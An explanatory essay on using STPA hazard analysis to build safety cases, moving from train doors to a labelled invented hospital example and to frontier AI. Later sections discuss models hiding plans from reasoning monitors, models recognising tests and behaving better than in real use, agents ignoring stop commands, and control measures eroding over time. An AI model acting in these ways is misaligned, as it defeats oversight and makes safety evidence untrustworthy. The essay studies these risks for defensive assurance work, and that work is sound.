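Bloomfield and Rushby call a probability *internal* if it is part of a claim, as in "The probability of UCA1 is below 0.001 per door per year", and *external* if it describes how strongly someone believes a claim, such as 90% confidence that it is true. STPA supplies neither kind of probability; it identifies ways a loss could occur without estimating how often each will happen.

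The internal numbers in the door branch come from a reliability test and a fault injection test, and others could come from a fault tree. Software is harder to quantify because it does not wear out. A missing rule causes harm every time the train enters a state that needs it, so the team would have to estimate how often that happens, perhaps from logs of how often the speed signal is lost at a station.

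Adding up the rates of the listed scenarios leaves out any cause that nobody thought of, even if the estimate for each scenario is good. The claim that H1 stays below 0.005 per door per year therefore also needs a limit on the rate from unlisted causes. Analysis of the list cannot provide that limit, but operating experience can. If 600 doors run for a year and none closes on a person, the rate of H1 from all causes, listed or not, is below 0.005 per door per year with 95% confidence.

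This works only if staff would notice and record every such event, and only after the doors have entered service. It is also impractical for rare disasters, because supporting a limit of one in a million per door per year would take about three million door-years without an event. For losses that rare, the team has to rely on the design and the quality of the analysis, and it should say so instead of quoting a number that covers only the scenarios on its list.

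### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Leveson doubts that anyone should use STPA to build a safety case. According to the Surfing Complexity blog post *Safe by design?* (2020), she wrote on the final slide of a July 2020 talk that hazard analysis can help find problems but cannot prove that none exist. She wrote that anyone who uses it to prove a system safe misuses it, and argued that the right psychological goal is exploration, not confirmation.

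This builds on earlier criticism. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) examines the role of safety cases in regulation. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites her work for the charge of confirmation bias. Her white paper on GSN, dated July 2020 in *Nancy's White Papers*, repeats the handbook's complaint about assuring safety after the design is complete.

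In testimony that appears in MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, she also describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. Her example is the British Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report on the loss severely criticised the aircraft's safety case.

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same report, quoting Haddon-Cave's conclusion that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. The report supports both readings, because Haddon-Cave also found that the Nimrod safety case missed the key dangers and was virtually worthless. The disagreement is over whether ordinary organisations under pressure can be expected to write good safety cases,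 which a single accident cannot settle.

Accident rates have not settled the question either. Leveson stated in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that she had not substantiated this. In a January 2026 white paper on MIT's list of STPA publications, Leveson credits the systems approach with significantly reducing accident rates, particularly in aviation. Oil rigs and airliners differ in so many ways that neither comparison can isolate the effect of a method.

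Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are researchers at York, where GSN originated, but in *Safety Cases* they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk and describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. They reject the premise that teams produce safety cases only at the end of development, pointing out that early work at both York and Adelard called for building the case alongside the system. They argue that the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

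They outline a study that would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that an aviation software standard requires. It would count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. They expect a more rigorous argument to make little difference for conventional aircraft brakes but more for a system that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Such a study would be expensive, so they recommend case studies of real projects as a more practical start.

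Hawkins later proposed changing how teams write the case. The developer adds one level of the argument, looks for significant challenges to it and deals with them before going on to the next level. An independent review follows. This directly addresses late paperwork, because a challenge can still change the design. It is less convincing against bias, because the person who wrote the argument is also the first to challenge it. The insulin pump example illustrates the method but is not a trial on a real project, so by the standard Hawkins set with Habli and Alexander, it has explanatory value but no external validity.

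Whether outside reviewers correct the bias is also disputed. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae paraphrased Leveson's worry that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting it. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the problem is so big, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs. His question is fair, but answering it requires measuring how many flaws those engineers miss.

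Starting from STPA answers part of the objection. Analysts begin by looking for ways the system could cause harm, and they can do so before the design exists, which is the exploration Leveson asks for. Each UCA, such as "The controller gives the open command while the train is moving", is also a rebutting defeater because it directly contradicts a claim the team wants to make. The team therefore begins with a list of reasons its case might be wrong.

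The bias can return when the team turns those dangers into claims, and is probably strongest in the completeness claims. An engineer who has spent months on 60 scenarios has little desire to find another, especially under a deadline. Generating the case automatically doesn't reduce this bias and can add paperwork, because a program can produce hundreds of tidy goals overnight.

A reviewer can check for this problem by asking what the analysis changed. If the STPA led to a new interlock, a different sensor or a rewritten requirement, the team was probably using it to explore. If it produced several hundred entries but the design did not change, either the first design was unusually good or the team was looking for confirmation. The dates on the STPA records and the design changes will often show whether the team was exploring or looking for confirmation.

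## Using the method for AI systems

Unlike a train door, which has four commands and software that rarely changes, frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) can write code, browse the web and give medical advice, and their developers discover some of these abilities only after training. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the protective measures they will take once a model reaches certain capabilities. Mylius examined these frameworks in 2025 and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He proposed using STPA to find them.

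### Why Mylius proposed STPA

Mylius's main argument is that a model can cause harm through the system around it. An AI company surrounds a model with input filters, output monitors, identity checks, human reviewers and emergency procedures. Each can work as designed while the combination fails, as happened with the Mars lander's sensors and software. Testing the model alone will not reveal such a failure, but a control structure includes the people and teams around the model. Mylius applied STPA to a published safety case sketch for an AI company's internal agent and found technical, human and organisational causes that the sketch had not made explicit, though it was never meant to be exhaustive. Recent sketches of this kind use CAE, and he wrote his eight-step pattern in the same notation.

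He also sees uses for the results outside the safety case. Suppose a monitor reads a model's written reasoning and works only while the model cannot hide its plans there. STPA would show that the company depends on this inability, so it needs to test whether the model can hide its plans and set a threshold at which to add other safeguards. The company can also use test results to correct the process models in the STPA, and real incidents to check its loss scenarios.

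Mylius expects developers to object that STPA is slow, expensive and subjective. He suggests that one or two people try it on a single threat, record their hours and compare their findings with what the company already knew. This trial would take little effort and would show whether STPA finds anything new, though not how much it misses. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence. Mylius replies that a company without such a case would still assess its risks better with STPA's loss scenarios than without them.

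Outsiders can't easily tell who has adopted the method, because a developer could use STPA without publishing the results. In June 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) was still recommending that frontier developers use such methods. Two Google employees taught a session with John Thomas at MIT in March 2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), but it dealt with software outages, as Google's earlier pilot did. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The institute's researchers built the sketch that Mylius analysed, but he did the STPA himself.

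### A hospital example

The following example and its figures are invented. When a patient is ready to go home, a language model reads the hospital's notes and drafts a list of the medicines the patient should take. A pharmacist approves, corrects or rejects the draft, and the patient follows the approved list.

| STPA item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss L1 | A medicine, or the lack of one, injures a patient. |
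| Hazard H1 | A patient has an approved list that contains a dangerous error. |
| UCA1 | The pharmacist approves a draft that contains a dangerous error. |
| Loss scenario LS1 | The pharmacist has 60 drafts waiting. The screen shows only the new draft, so she cannot see that the model has left out a blood thinner. She believes the list is complete and approves it. |
| Mitigation M1 | The screen shows the draft beside the patient's previous list, and the pharmacist has to confirm each difference. |
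| Mitigation M2 | No pharmacist reviews more than 15 drafts an hour. |

In LS1, the pharmacist has a wrong process model because the screen gives her poor feedback. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the causes that analysts using STPA commonly consider for a human operator's unsafe actions: missing, late or unclear feedback, a wrong mental model of the system, and mistakes in procedures or instructions. The last suggests another scenario, in which the hospital's guidelines tell pharmacists to check every dose but do not mention missing medicines.

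In CAE, the branch looks like this:

```
C1  Errors in medication lists injure no more patients than the
    hospital has agreed to tolerate.  (L1)
  Concretion: from injuries to errors in approved lists  [W1]
  C2  At most 1 in 2,500 approved lists contains a dangerous error.  (H1)
    Calculation: 0.02 x 0.02 = 0.0004  [W2]
    C3  At most 2 in 100 drafts contain a dangerous error.
      Evidence incorporation -> E1  Audit of drafts
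    C4  Pharmacists approve at most 2 in 100 of the drafts that
        contain a dangerous error.  (UCA1)
      Calculation: add the two limits below  [W3]
      C5  Workload and poor display cause them to approve
          at most 1 in 100 of these drafts.  (LS1)
        Substitution: from ordinary shifts to a trial  [W4]
        C6  In the trial, pharmacists with the new screen (M1) and the
            workload limit (M2) caught all 300 planted errors.
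          Evidence incorporation  [W5]
          E2  Trial report
      C7  All other scenarios on the list together cause them to
          approve at most 1 in 100.  (no support yet)
```

At a rate of one dangerous error per 2,500 lists, a hospital that approves 50,000 lists a year could send 20 patients home with a dangerous error. W1 must show why the hospital can tolerate that. W2 must show that pharmacists do not add errors of their own when they correct a draft, because the calculation counts only the model's errors. W3 is the claim that the list of scenarios is complete.

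By the same reasoning as for the door sensor's 300 sensor-years, the trial limits the miss rate to about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for errors, pharmacists and working conditions like those in the trial. W4 has to justify applying the result to ordinary shifts, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- **The errors may differ.** Researchers can plant only errors they think of. The model's own errors may look more plausible, especially if it adds an explanation. Carlucci and colleagues describe this problem in code review, where a reviewer who reads an AI agent's explanation tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. They inferred it from public documents and did not measure it.
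- **Errors are rarer in practice.** If the trial used 900 drafts, one in three contained an error. On an ordinary shift it is at most one in 50, and people who seldom find anything tend to search less carefully.
- **The pharmacists may differ.** If ten volunteers each reviewed 30 of the errors, the trial provides little evidence about a tired colleague who did not volunteer.
- **Pharmacists could catch every error by rejecting every draft.** The report therefore also has to give the number of correct drafts they rejected, because a patient who waits too long for a list may miss a dose.

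The new screen also doesn't flag omissions carried over from the previous list. If that list already omitted the blood thinner, the screen shows no difference and the pharmacist has nothing to confirm. The trial could have missed this problem if the researchers planted errors only by changing correct lists.

The hospital could get better evidence by planting errors in a few drafts on ordinary shifts, without warning, and using software to keep those drafts from reaching patients. But if that software failed, the test could injure someone, so the team would need to include the test in the next round of STPA.

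### Published STPA studies of AI systems

Researchers have applied STPA to simpler machine learning systems as well as to frontier models. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* tested whether it could identify social and ethical risks in two representative systems. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) did three case studies, on linear regression, reinforcement learning and generative models. They found that STPA's main concepts and steps applied with a few adaptations, which they documented in a guideline called PHASE. Their work shows that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but not that it finds most of the hazards.

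The closest published parallel to the hospital example is *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026), which analyses how a clinician works with an AI system that helps to diagnose patients. The first hazard it lists is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, and the second is the opposite, algorithm aversion. Listing both is useful because a warning that reduces overreliance could lead clinicians to ignore correct advice.

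But neither hazard would be easy to use in a safety case. "The clinician must not rely too heavily on the system" is hard to test until someone defines "too heavily". Overreliance also seems to fit better in a loss scenario, as a reason a clinician might accept a wrong diagnosis. The hazard would then be that a patient is treated based on a wrong diagnosis, and an audit of patient records could show how often that happens.

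For frontier AI, Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a generic company whose own engineers use an AI coding agent. In one of their unsafe control actions (UCAs), the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The team may have correctly decided to stop it but had to wait for an internal procedure, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. Both can happen without any component failing. A safety case would therefore need a claim about the time from warning to shutdown, with a limit based on how fast the agent can do damage.

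Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, STECA, to look for gaps in a description of how an AI company governs its models. They compiled the description from safety frameworks, other company reports and regulation. In these sources, they found someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. They acknowledge that the company may well have such a person. Still, an outside reviewer could not accept a claim that the company will restrict a dangerous model without knowing who gives that command and on what information.

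Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which make judgements easier to audit but don't remove the need for them. This variation is reasonable in an exploratory study, but a safety case built on one team's results would need another team to repeat the analysis independently. They also used a language model to generate candidate loss scenarios and warn that this does not guarantee full coverage.

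*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) supports step 4 with prompts about the characteristics of AI for each part of a control loop. The prompts are meant to help analysts find causes they might otherwise overlook, and the paper demonstrates them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The framework covers a simple kind of control system and does not yet fully address groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or control that people and AI share, where help would be especially useful.

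### Losses that are hard to list

The train door's stakeholders can agree that nobody should fall out of the train, but agreement is harder for a frontier model, even on a loss as widely discussed as "loss of control". Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues quote two definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If an agent ignored stop commands for an afternoon until engineers cut its power, the company would have lost control under the EU definition but arguably not under the report's.

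Analysts also have to decide whether loss of control is a loss or a hazard. If they treat it as a loss, any episode of lost control counts as a failure, even if no harm follows. If they treat it as a hazard, they have to name the harm it could lead to, and an episode without harm is only a near miss. Carlucci and colleagues treated it as a loss, specifically the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

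The list of losses also depends on whose losses count. All six losses in their analysis are from the company's point of view, and they admit that this appears to understate the stakes. If a model is stolen, the company loses property, but the theft may also spread a dangerous tool that threatens everyone else. The company might accept a 1% chance of losing the property even if the public would not accept a 1% chance of the consequences. A safety case built on the company's list therefore needs a narrow top claim or a wider group of stakeholders.

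Some frontier safety cases cover only catastrophes, such as events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only above that threshold. STPA partly answers this because it assigns severity to losses rather than hazards. The model's pursuit of the wrong goal is the same state whether the resulting loss is small or large, so analysts can list the hazard once and link it to both losses.

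### Models that change

A hospital that rents a language model may not control when the model changes, whereas a door controller's software stays the same until an engineer replaces it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that the supplier can update the model without notice. The hospital's audit of drafts (E1) would then cover a model it no longer uses. It would help to fix the version in the contract and to record which version wrote each draft. Tetteh and colleagues found a similar hazard when they analysed their own drafting tool, in which two items could come from different model versions without any indication.

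Even a better model can undermine the case. Suppose an update reduces dangerous errors from 2 in 100 drafts to 2 in 1,000. After months of nearly perfect drafts, the pharmacists check less carefully and miss 20% of the errors instead of 2%:

```
Before the update:        0.02  x 0.02 = 0.0004
After months of trust:    0.002 x 0.20 = 0.0004
```

The patients are no safer, although every test of the model alone shows a tenfold improvement. The safety case needs regular measurements of the pharmacists' performance as well as the model's.

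Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar decline at AI companies. They identified it with a third method, FRAM, which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm. In their account, staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards at once. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they have not confirmed that this happens. They recommend that companies report figures such as the time from alert to intervention and the number and age of exceptions. These figures could support a safety case's claim that a mitigation is still working a year after its test.

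### Tests that a model may recognise

Test results predict how a model will behave in real use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, which makes good results harder to interpret.

Suppose a model passes 300 safety tests without a harmful action, which would normally show with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful actions is below about 1%. If in 96% of them it suspected that it was being tested, only 12 show how it behaves without that suspicion. Twelve passes show with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 22%, because 0.78^12 is about 0.05. This bound is pessimistic if suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior, but somebody has to show that it doesn't. In CAE, that justification belongs in the side-claim of the substitution from tests to real use. A model might also suspect a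 test without writing this down, so the absence of written suspicion is weak evidence that it had none.

The same doubt applies to the hospital's audit if the model can tell test patients from real ones. The hospital can largely avoid this problem by auditing drafts the model has already written for real patients, but a developer testing for catastrophic behaviour cannot simply wait for real cases.

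Mitigations that work whatever the model does are easier to support. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to identify hazards, then information flow control software to enforce the resulting constraints. The software tracks where data comes from and blocks forbidden transfers. Even an agent that can recognise a test cannot send patient records through a channel that the software blocks. The team still has to show that the software covers every channel and that its rules are right. This approach also does little against harms that need no forbidden transfer, such as a plausible but wrong medication list.

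### Confidence and outside review

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* takes a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks and calculates that 95% confidence in the fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each component. According to the paper, this result applies to independent claims that all have to be true, and other structures might do better. But few people could justify 99.3% confidence that a model will not behave differently after release, and a full case has far more than seven components.

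The paper proposes using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates more reproducible, though several models can make the same mistake. The paper's recommendation to involve challengers from outside the company is easier to accept, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

Suppose such a challenger reviews a developer's claim that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm. She agrees, but mainly because the models cannot yet do much damage, not because she trusts the safeguards.

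In a CAE case, the top claim would then depend mostly on the sub-claim about limited capabilities, which weakens with each more capable model. If she also doubts that the developer's methods would have detected a higher risk, she should record this as an undercutting defeater, because the risk may still be low. She needs more than the published case to judge the monitoring. Because the details could help attackers, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies publish only aggregate or redacted figures and give the full operational data to a designated auditor in confidence.

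STPA could help with some of these problems by showing how monitoring might fail and which claims depend on the model having limited capabilities, but it could not provide the missing evidence about the model's aims.

### Where STPA fits in other AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on frontier safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. In their view, this work bases its claims of safety on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They want developers to start by identifying hazards, track them in a hazard log, and keep assessing risks until the system is retired. Developers would use STPA at the start and record the hazards and loss scenarios it identifies in the log.

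Their GSN example shows why that step matters. Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two events: a model that hides its real aims, and a model that helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two events are enough to illustrate the structure, but a real case would need a longer list and a goal stating that the list is complete. STPA could contribute to both.

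*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides a GSN case into modules. The top module is an ethical argument about the balance between safety and values such as fairness and human autonomy. Below it, a system argument covers the AI in its surroundings, and further arguments cover the models. STPA fits in the system argument, which breaks safety down by hazardous scenario. An assurance claim point there concerns how the team generated, reviewed and updated the scenarios, which the records of an STPA would show directly.

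This structure can trace a hazard down to a model's training. In one of Habli and colleagues' examples, a model recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and a sudden large change in dose is hazardous. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Retraining the model with a penalty for large changes reduced the figure to 8%. The model improved, but the system argument still needs either a reason why 8% is acceptable or a way to catch the remaining cases.

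Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the hazards of an AI system before it operates, because new capabilities and risks appear only in realistic tests. Their CAE templates therefore include the discovery of new risks in the safety case. When testers find a new risk, the team explains its cause, adds a mitigation and measures the remaining risk. STPA could provide the first list of hazards, and each newly discovered risk could become a new loss scenario.

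Their objection is weaker against STPA than against methods that start from known failures, because analysts can write "The model drafts a list with a dangerous error" without knowing which error or why the model makes it. It is stronger when a model gains new ways to act. If the hospital later lets the model send lists directly to patients, the pharmacist's approval no longer protects them, and the team has to redraw the control structure before it can rely on any claim that depends on it.

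Another of Lee and colleagues' patterns is used to argue that a system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. The hospital could use this pattern if it has no agreed limit for injuries, and could use the UCAs to decide what to compare. Pharmacists may approve fewer lists with dangerous errors than they did when doctors wrote the lists by hand, but take longer to approve correct ones. Comparing only error rates would miss the patients who go home without a list.
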